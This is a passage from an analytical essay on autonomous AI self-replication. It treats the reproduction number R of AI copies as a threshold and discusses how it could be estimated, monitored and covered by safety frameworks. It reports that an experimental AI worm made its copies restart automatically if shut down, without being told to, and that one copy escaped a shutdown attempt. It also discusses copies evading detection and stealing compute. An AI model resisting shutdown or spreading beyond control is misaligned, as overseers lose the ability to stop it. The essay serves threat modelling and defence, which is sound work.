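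Some readers took this as reassurance about dangerous AI. An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities in larger models. Schaeffer and colleagues were more careful in their paper, writing that they did not claim emergent abilities were impossible.

Later work has found thresholds that remain when the scoring method changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared their results on 12 sets of questions with their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On eight sets, the models improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical problems, they did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.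 Continuous scores on the exam questions also showed the threshold. Performance rose gradually past the threshold, so the curve for these abilities has the same kind of corner as the curve for survival at R = 1.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) provides an even closer parallel. The researchers trained hundreds of small models, and those of the same size differed only in their random starting values and other chance details of training. Some models learned to add numbers longer than any they had practised on, while others of the same size failed, and few fell in between. This split remained under a continuous score. The share of models that succeeded mostly rose gradually with size, although the most common result jumped from failure to success. Similarly, each chain of AI copies either dies out or becomes established, while the proportion that become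 established rises smoothly with R. No model succeeded below a certain size, just as no chain lasts below R = 1.

The dispute about abilities is still open, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) shows. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that some jumps are real and others are not, depending on the task and on how the model learned. Schaeffer and Koyejo's later paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), examines why specific abilities are still hard to predict although pre-training loss is not.

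### Does the argument apply to replication?

Gradual gains in the reliability of each step can explain a sudden rise in the score on a replication test. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the RepliBench tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. If each test consisted of ten equally hard steps, the reliability of a single step would have needed to rise only from 74 to 95 per cent. That would be solid progress over more than two years, but not a sudden jump. The real tests are less uniform, and an average over them can hide the few weak steps that still hold models back.

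However, an all-or-nothing score suits replication. An answer with four of five digits correct is nearly right and might even be useful, but a server with nine tenths of a model's weights can't run a copy, so it adds nothing to R. The mirage argument shows that a steep rise need not come from a sudden change inside the model, but it does not make the rise in R any less steep.

The threshold at R = 1 is even harder to dismiss as an artefact of measurement. Schaeffer and colleagues removed jumps by changing the scale on which they measured success, but changing the scale for R only relabels the threshold, which moves to zero if we use the logarithm of R or the growth rate. The same prices, abilities and removal rates still separate populations that can last from those that can't, and a population that has died out has no copies left on any scale.

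Changing the outcome is a better way to remove the corner. Ten generations after a single copy starts, the average number of copies running is R¹⁰, which is 0.6 at an R of 0.95, 1 at an R of one and 1.6 at an R of 1.05. This curve has no corner, but its smoothness depends on counting after only ten generations. After 200 generations, if nothing limits growth, the average is 0.00004 copies at an R of 0.95 and about 17,000 at 1.05. The ten-generation average leaves out a real difference in whether the population persists.

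A sharp threshold in R does not imply a sharp threshold in ability. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) makes this point about a different process, in which AI helps to develop better AI. He defines a reproduction number for improvements, which compares how much each improvement speeds up later research with how much harder further progress becomes. Improvements amplify themselves once this number exceeds one, but that can happen at any level of ability. R for copies can also exceed one at any level of ability, because it also depends on their surroundings.

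### How long it takes for the difference to show

The sceptic's argument is stronger for short periods. The table gives the chance that a chain started from one copy is still running after a given time, assuming constant rates and copies that last ten days on average.

| Time since the start | R = 0.95 | R = 1 | R = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 49.4% | 50.0% | 50.6% |
| 100 days | 7.2% | 9.1% | 11.3% |
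| 1,000 days | 0.03% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| No time limit | 0 | 0 | 4.8% |

After ten days the three columns are practically the same. After 1,000 days, a chain is about 140 times as likely to still be running at an R of 1.05 as at 0.95. The corner at R = 1 appears in the bottom row and takes years to emerge at these lifetimes. A government concerned only with the next three months has little reason to treat 0.95 and 1.05 differently, except that the second population will not go away if left alone.

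In Burtsev's model, the rate at which improvements amplify themselves also passes smoothly through zero, so a process that has just crossed the threshold may look like ordinary progress.

### How small populations blur the threshold

Even with unlimited time, a small niche has no sharp threshold. In *Size of Outbreaks Near the Epidemic Threshold*, Ben-Naim and Krapivsky calculated the width of the gradual transition for an infection that each individual can catch only once. The same argument applies directly to copies that can use each machine only once, for example because its owner patches it afterwards.

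Suppose R is exactly one and there are N machines. When a chain has used up n of them, a share n/N of its attempts fail, so the effective R has fallen to 1 − n/N. The average chain below the threshold has 1/(1 − R) copies, which in this case is N/n. But there is another way to estimate the average. In an unlimited niche at R = 1, the chance that a chain has exactly n copies falls in proportion to n^(−3/2). If chains cannot grow beyond n copies, the average size is then roughly √n. The two estimates agree if

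√n = N/n, so n = N^(2/3)

The largest chains therefore have about N^(2/3) copies, and the average chain has about N^(1/3). With a million machines, that is 10,000 and 100.

The blur covers the values of R at which the limited number of machines matters more than the exact value of R. Chains with an R slightly below one would have 1/(1 − R) copies on average in an unlimited niche. If that is more than N^(1/3), the niche is too small for them to reach that average. The blur therefore extends to a distance of about

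N^(−1/3)

on either side of R = 1. With 1,000 machines, according to Ben-Naim and Krapivsky, it runs from roughly 0.9 to 1.1. Chains in this range are neither reliably small nor able to take over a large share of the niche.

The blur is narrower if copies can retake a machine as soon as it becomes free, as Mozi seems to do with household devices, because only the machines occupied at the time limit further spread. Lalley gives theorems for both cases, and the width here is about N^(−1/2).

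| Machines or other places for a copy | Blur on either side of R = 1, each place used once | Blur if places can be reused |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 31% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3% |
| 133,000 | 2% | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.1% |

These widths are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the formulas leave out constant factors. But a network of 33 machines, the size that Guan and colleagues used for their worm, is still much too small to have a clear threshold. An experiment would need about 8,000 machines to narrow the width to 5 per cent if copies could use each machine only once, or about 400 if they could reuse them. At internet scale, the width hardly matters unless the niche is very small.

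Lalley also notes that every epidemic of these kinds in a finite population eventually ends, whatever the value of R. A run of bad luck will sooner or later remove every copy. This matters little in a large niche. With reusable room for 133,000 copies and an R of 1.05, the population settles at about 6,300, and chance typically moves it up or down by a few hundred. With room for only 1,000 copies and the same R, it settles at about 48 and typically moves up or down by about 30, so it would probably die out within a few years even though it counts as self-sustaining.

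New starts also blur the threshold. Iron has a sharp magnetic transition near 770 °C, but holding a magnet beside it smooths the transition, because the iron then stays slightly magnetic at every temperature. A steady stream of new starts has the same effect on a population of copies. In the niche with room for 133,000 copies, one start a day would keep about 200 running at an R of 0.95, 1,150 at an R of one and 6,500 at 1.05. The number still rises steeply as R passes one, but there is no longer a sharp point where the rise begins.

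### Many niches instead of one

The discussion so far has used a single R, but copies could occupy many separate niches. Some might earn money from customers, while others might run on television boxes or servers that companies never patch. Each niche would have its own prices, defenders and R.

Suppose there are many niches of equal size, and R ranges evenly from half the average in the worst niche to one and a half times the average in the best. As models improve, R rises by the same proportion in every niche. The best niche reaches the threshold of one when the average R is 0.67. Copies then occupy 0.2 per cent of all places at an average R of 0.7, 2 per cent at 0.8 and 9 per cent at 1.0. Occupancy in each niche starts to rise abruptly at that niche's own threshold, but the total curves gently upwards from zero, so the total alone would not show a moment at which AI replication became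 self-sustaining.

This smoothing requires niches that copies seldom move between. *The structure of infectious disease outbreaks across the animal-human interface* (2013) studies an infection with one R among animals and another among people. The whole system reaches its threshold when the larger R reaches one. The population with the smaller R can still have many cases, because infections keep arriving from the other population. Similarly, a niche where AI copies have an R above one could supply copies to niches that would otherwise be empty.

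If copies move freely in both directions, the niches have one joint threshold, and they may cross it even if no niche could sustain copies alone. Burtsev finds the same for research groups that share their improvements. Separate niches therefore weaken the case for a single dramatic moment, but an average R below one doesn't show that the world is safe, because R may be well above the average in the best niche for copies.

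### Persistence is not the same as harm

A population of self-copying programs can be permanent without being dangerous, though Grey and Segerie treat autonomous replication as an existential risk in itself because it could lead to a permanent loss of human control. Programs have been copying themselves inside computers for decades. Dogariu and Pouwelse recall Tierra, an experiment in which small programs competed for memory and processor time in a simulated environment. Parasites appeared among them without anyone designing them. Dogariu and Pouwelse's servers are built to rent real machines. With enough paying customers, the servers could last for decades as a file-sharing service that nobody could easily close.

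A population can also do harm before it dies out. If each copy lasts ten days, a hundred starts at an R of 0.95 produce about 2,000 copies before every chain ends, which adds up to about 20,000 days of running time. A self-sustaining population of 48 copies runs for a total of about 17,500 days in a year. If every copy does the same harm per day, the chains that die out do slightly more damage in total than the self-sustaining population does in its first year. They would do far more if their copies were skilled hackers and the self-sustaining ones sent spam.

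Grey and Segerie's concern is more convincing over longer periods. The doomed chains stop after 20,000 days of work, but the surviving population adds another 17,500 days every year and may switch to more capable models as they appear. Harm in any one year can therefore rise smoothly as R passes one, while total harm over an unlimited future has a real threshold there. How much that matters depends on whether defenders could later push R back below one, and on what the copies could do in the meantime.

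### Four meanings of "abrupt"

People who call the crossing abrupt may mean an abrupt change in the models' abilities, the eventual fate of the copies, the speed of events or the damage. These claims need different assumptions, and only the one about eventual fate follows from R passing one.

| What might change abruptly | In the basic model | Assumptions behind that answer | What would change it |
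|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | No | Skill at each step improves gradually, although R may rise steeply because all the steps must succeed | A new model or tool that suddenly fixes the weakest step |
| Eventual fate | Yes, but with a corner instead of a jump | A large niche, no steady supply of new starts, and copies that neither help one another nor improve | Cooperation can turn the corner into a jump; small niches, new starts and improving copies blur it |
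| Time | No, growth is slow at first and speeds up later | R rises gradually and copies last for days or longer | A model release that lifts R well above one overnight, or copies that reproduce within hours |
| Harm | No, for harm in any one year | Harm is proportional to the number of copies, and their abilities change gradually | A cooperative jump in numbers, an upgrade to a much more capable model, or damage that begins only above a certain number of copies |

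## Whether the threshold can be seen in advance

Counting the copies in chains that die out could show how close R is to one before R reaches it. When R is below one, the average chain has 1/(1 − R) copies, so a rise in that average from 2 to 10 means that R has risen from 0.5 to 0.9. Nobody seems to keep such counts for AI copies. Developers test whether their models can carry out the steps of replication, but R also depends on how long copies last, how much they earn and how fast defenders remove them.

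### Estimating R from small chains

Turned round, the formula gives an estimate of R:

R = 1 − 1/(average chain size)

Epidemiologists estimate R from the sizes of transmission chains for infections that people catch from animals but seldom pass on. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity*, applied this method to 125 clusters of monkeypox cases from the Democratic Republic of Congo in the early 1980s. They estimated an R of 0.30 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.42), which corresponds to an average chain of about 1.4 cases. Contact tracing, which reconstructs who infected whom, gave the same estimate and interval. Investigators might therefore be able to estimate R for AI copies without knowing which copy started which, as long as they could tell which copies belonged to the same chain.

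A single large chain can also be a warning. At the monkeypox values, there was a 99.9 per cent chance that all of 100 chains would have fewer than 31 cases, so a chain of 31 would almost certainly mean R had risen. For AI copies with constant rates of copying and removal, fewer than one chain in a thousand would exceed 25 copies at an R of 0.5, compared with about seven in a hundred at an R of 0.9.

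These limits depend on how evenly copies reproduce. If Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith had assumed that patients differ less in how many people they infect, their limit would have been 16 cases instead of 31, and some ordinary chains would have caused false alarms. Uneven copying can also hide a high R. Under constant rates, if R is 0.9, an estimate from 100 finished chains would usually be within about 0.08 of the true value. R is also 0.9 if one copy in a hundred leaves 90 successors and the rest leave none, but then there is a 37 per cent chance that each of the 100 chains consists of a single copy, which would make the estimate zero.

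If investigators overlook copies at random, chains look smaller than they are and the estimate of the reproduction number is too low. The estimate is too high if they find one copy and then trace the rest of its chain, because they miss many small chains entirely. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith found the method fairly reliable when investigators observe at least 80 per cent of cases, which would be hard to achieve with copies that hide.

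Investigators also have to identify which copies were released separately. If two people release the same agent independently, one copy may appear to have started the other, which makes R seem higher. The total number of copies is not enough to estimate R. Monkeypox became 20 times as common after the eradication of smallpox, but it was impossible to tell from that increase alone whether people were infecting one another more often or catching it from animals more often. The number of AI copies outside human control could likewise grow twentyfold because more people release them, with no change in R.

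Even perfect records of finished chains can't show whether R is above or below one. Under constant rates, the chains that die out at an R of 1.25 have exactly the same distribution of sizes as those at an R of 0.8, with an average of five copies, because when R is above one, only chains that happen to stay small die out. The two cases differ in the chains that don't end. At an R of 1.25, one start in five leads to a lasting population, so anyone who sets aside unfinished chains until they are over discards the evidence that would distinguish the two cases.

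### The family-tree trap

The average number of successors per copy across a chain's whole family tree is always below one, so it can't show whether the reproduction number is above one. Every copy except the first is the successor of another copy, so a tree of n copies contains n − 1 successors, and the average is (n − 1)/n.

The worm that Guan and colleagues tested spread from one attacking machine to an average of 20.4 others. Counting the original, 21.4 copies produced 20.4 new ones, an average of 0.95 each. Any outbreak of that size that starts from one machine gives the same average, whether the worm was spreading with difficulty or had infected every machine it could find, so the 0.95 doesn't show that the worm was below the threshold.

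The chain-size formula also gives 0.95 (1 − 1/21.4). It works for monkeypox because those chains ended when patients infected no one else. But the worm's copies were still running when the researchers stopped the experiment, and many of the youngest had had little time to start successors.

Growth from one generation to the next gives a better estimate. The longest line of descent had about five generations on average. If every copy started R others, five generations would add

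R + R² + R³ + R⁴ + R⁵

copies, which equals 20.4 when R is about 1.5. This too is crude. The later copies had less time and fewer machines left to attack, which lowers the estimate. More fundamentally, nobody was removing copies. The figure of 1.5 therefore describes a single undefended week, and a longer experiment on a larger network would probably have produced a higher one.

Researchers can estimate R, the average number of successors per copy, by following a group of copies from start to finish and counting the successors of each, including those that leave none. If the rates of copying and stopping are roughly constant, they can instead divide the number of copies started by the number that stop in the same period. If 120 start and 100 stop, R is about 1.2. Near the threshold, researchers would need about 3,000 complete life histories to determine R to within 0.05, and more if a few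 copies produce most of the successors.

The records would have to include:

- when each copy started, and whether a person or another copy started it;
- when it stopped, and why;
- how many working successors it left;
- what it earned and spent, if it paid for its own computing;
- how many suitable machines or customers remained.

Researchers can't rely on the copies for this information. Guan and colleagues' worm could rewrite its own code, so the researchers inspected each machine directly instead of trusting the worm's logs. It can also be hard to tell when a copy has stopped. In two runs, the worm set a copy to restart automatically if someone shut it down, although nobody had told it to.

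One laboratory accident came close to the experiment most needed. The researchers had mistakenly packaged administrator passwords with the worm, which then spread rapidly. After 80 hours they tried to stop every copy but missed one, which still had the passwords and set off a second wave. They left this run out of their main results. A planned version could remove 10 per cent of copies a day in some runs and 20 or 30 per cent in others, on a network too large for the worm to fill. R would equal one at the removal rate where the population stopped growing.

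### Slower recovery as a warning sign

Another approach needs only the total number of copies over time. While R is below one, new starts can keep a small population going. If a burst of extra starts doubles that population, it gradually returns to its usual size, more slowly the closer R is to one. Researchers call this critical slowing down. Chance fluctuations also last longer as R approaches one, so they grow larger and each week's count becomes a better predictor of the next week's.

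With one start a day, constant rates and copies that last ten days on average, the signs would look like this:

| R | Average number of copies running | Typical fluctuation up or down | Time for a disturbance to halve | Correlation between counts a week apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 6 | 14 days | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 32 | 69 days | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 316 | 693 days | 0.99 |

The changes are large, but measuring them takes a long record. Nobody can tell from three months of data whether disturbances take 69 days or 693 days to halve.

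O'Regan and Drake (2013), in *Theory of early warning signals of disease emergence*, worked out these signs for two standard epidemic models and tried to detect them in simulations. They scored each sign on how well it distinguished diseases approaching the threshold from others, with 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing. Most signs scored close to 1 when vaccination was pushing an established disease towards elimination, but barely above 0.5 when a disease was about to emerge, because there are few cases before emergence and chance hides the trend. Defenders might therefore find these signs more useful when trying to end a population of copies than when trying to foresee one.

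In one notable success with real epidemics, Brett (2020) trained a program on simulated outbreaks to recognise the signs, and it anticipated the return of mumps to England in the mid-2000s by four years. But mumps returned slowly and in many places, which gave the program plenty of data. Tredennick, O'Dea and colleagues (2022) note in *Anticipating infectious disease re-emergence and elimination* that few studies have documented slowing down in real diseases.

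Early warning signals clearly failed before the second wave of COVID-19 in Europe. Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*, calculated ten indicators for 27 countries and found that they generally fell before the wave, when most should have risen. R had started to climb again before the first wave had died down, so the decline of the first wave hid any sign of the second. The theory behind the indicators applies only if R changes slowly compared with the time the population takes to settle.

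AI copies could easily break that condition. If a new open-weight model raised R from 0.95 to 1.6 overnight, as in the earlier example, there would be no gradual approach to detect. Monitoring public discussion may not help either. In the simulations in *Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment* (Olajide, Lutscher and Smith?, 2026), the same indicators had little predictive power when applied to social-media posts about a disease instead of reported cases.

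### A quiet period after the threshold

If the warning signs fail, the first large outbreak is a late signal, because it usually comes after R has passed one. Dibble, O'Dea and colleagues (2016), in *Waiting time to infectious disease emergence*, showed that the delay depends mainly on how often infections arrive from outside and how fast R is rising.

Suppose R rises by 0.05 a month, and count the time until there is an even chance that a lasting chain has begun. (The figures treat R as fixed while each chain is still small.)

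| New starts | Time after R passes one | R by then | Doubling time, if copies last ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | 1 month | 1.05 | 139 days |
| One a month | 6 months | 1.3 | 24 days |
| One a year | 2 years | 2.2 | 6 days |

With fewer escapes, the quiet period lasts longer, but the outbreak that ends it is faster. R could already be two even if a government had seen one escape a year and each had died out, a record that might reasonably reassure it.

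Dibble and colleagues point out that this also makes an outbreak harder to undo. Restoring the conditions from just before the outbreak may not be enough, because R had already passed one by then. If copies began to spread after a new model came out, forcing them back to the previous model might still leave R above one.

### What developers measure instead

Developers and safety institutes mostly measure whether a model can complete parts of the replication process. Air and colleagues note that *RepliBench*, for example, scored the parts separately and never ran them as one continuous process.

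| What R depends on | What existing tests measure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Success of each attempt | Success against targets that testers have prepared | Success against ordinary machines with defenders |
| Number of attempts | Time per attempt on a target that testers supply | Time spent finding suitable targets |
| Income beyond running costs | Quality of work on projects that testers supply | Payments to agents that have to find their own clients |
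| Lifetime | Very little, because testers decide when a trial ends | Time until owners, hosting companies or unpaid bills stop a copy |

No single pass mark on the first row would suit every case. For copies that make two attempts a day, R reaches one at a success rate of about 4 per cent if they last twelve days, and 50 per cent if they last one day.

The removal rate is probably the easiest missing quantity to measure, since researchers can study it without letting anything replicate. With permission from a hosting company's management, they could run harmless agents that behave like copies earning money to pay for their own hosting, and record how long the company's ordinary checks take to find them. This would show how long such copies last on one kind of host, though not how long they would last if they tried hard to avoid detection.

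### Replication in safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which abilities in a model call for stronger safeguards. Whether a framework lists an ability can matter a great deal. The research organisation GovAI reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

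Replication was on that first list, but Anthropic later demoted it to a checkpoint and then dropped it. The checkpoint tested general ability, specifically whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. As of July 2026, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes regular risk reports, with provisions for outside review. These reports could cover removal rates and lifetimes, which tests before release can't measure.

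OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* now places autonomous replication among its "Research Categories", areas that could pose risks of severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it was developing threat models and better tests for the research categories.

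The requirement that a danger be measurable creates a problem for replication. Nobody can measure R for AI copies without data on income and removal, and companies have less reason to collect those data while replication is off the tracked list. Zvi Mowshowitz objects more broadly, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, that it is hopeless to defend only against dangers one can describe in detail, particularly with autonomous replication. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the research categories but raises the concern that models might undermine safeguards without anyone noticing.

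OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control to include the inability to reliably shut down a model, which would describe a self-sustaining population well. But the definition applies to the outcome and does not help anyone notice that the reproduction number is approaching one.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, came closest to the idea of R. Its autonomy threshold concerned a model that could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 revision dropped that threshold and focused on other dangers, including models that could speed up AI research or undermine human control.

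METR also set aside a separate replication threshold in favour of one for general autonomy. A good argument for this is that earning money, renting servers and evading shutdown without help all require an agent to handle long and varied tasks, so a test of general autonomy should give warning before an agent can replicate.

The argument is weaker for copies that steal computing power. Guan and colleagues' worm used a small model, and its scaffolding made up for much of what the model lacked. The botnet Mozi kept going for years with no intelligence. In an easy environment, R can rise above one at a level of ability that no test of general autonomy would flag. It can also do so after a model's release, if someone writes better scaffolding or hosting companies become slower to close accounts.

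A threshold based on the number of copies in a chain would catch some of these cases. If earlier chains had averaged two copies, a chain of more than 25 would justify an urgent investigation, regardless of the model's test scores before release. But hosting companies know only about the accounts they close, and model developers know only about misuse of their own services, so they would have to pool their records to identify a chain that long.
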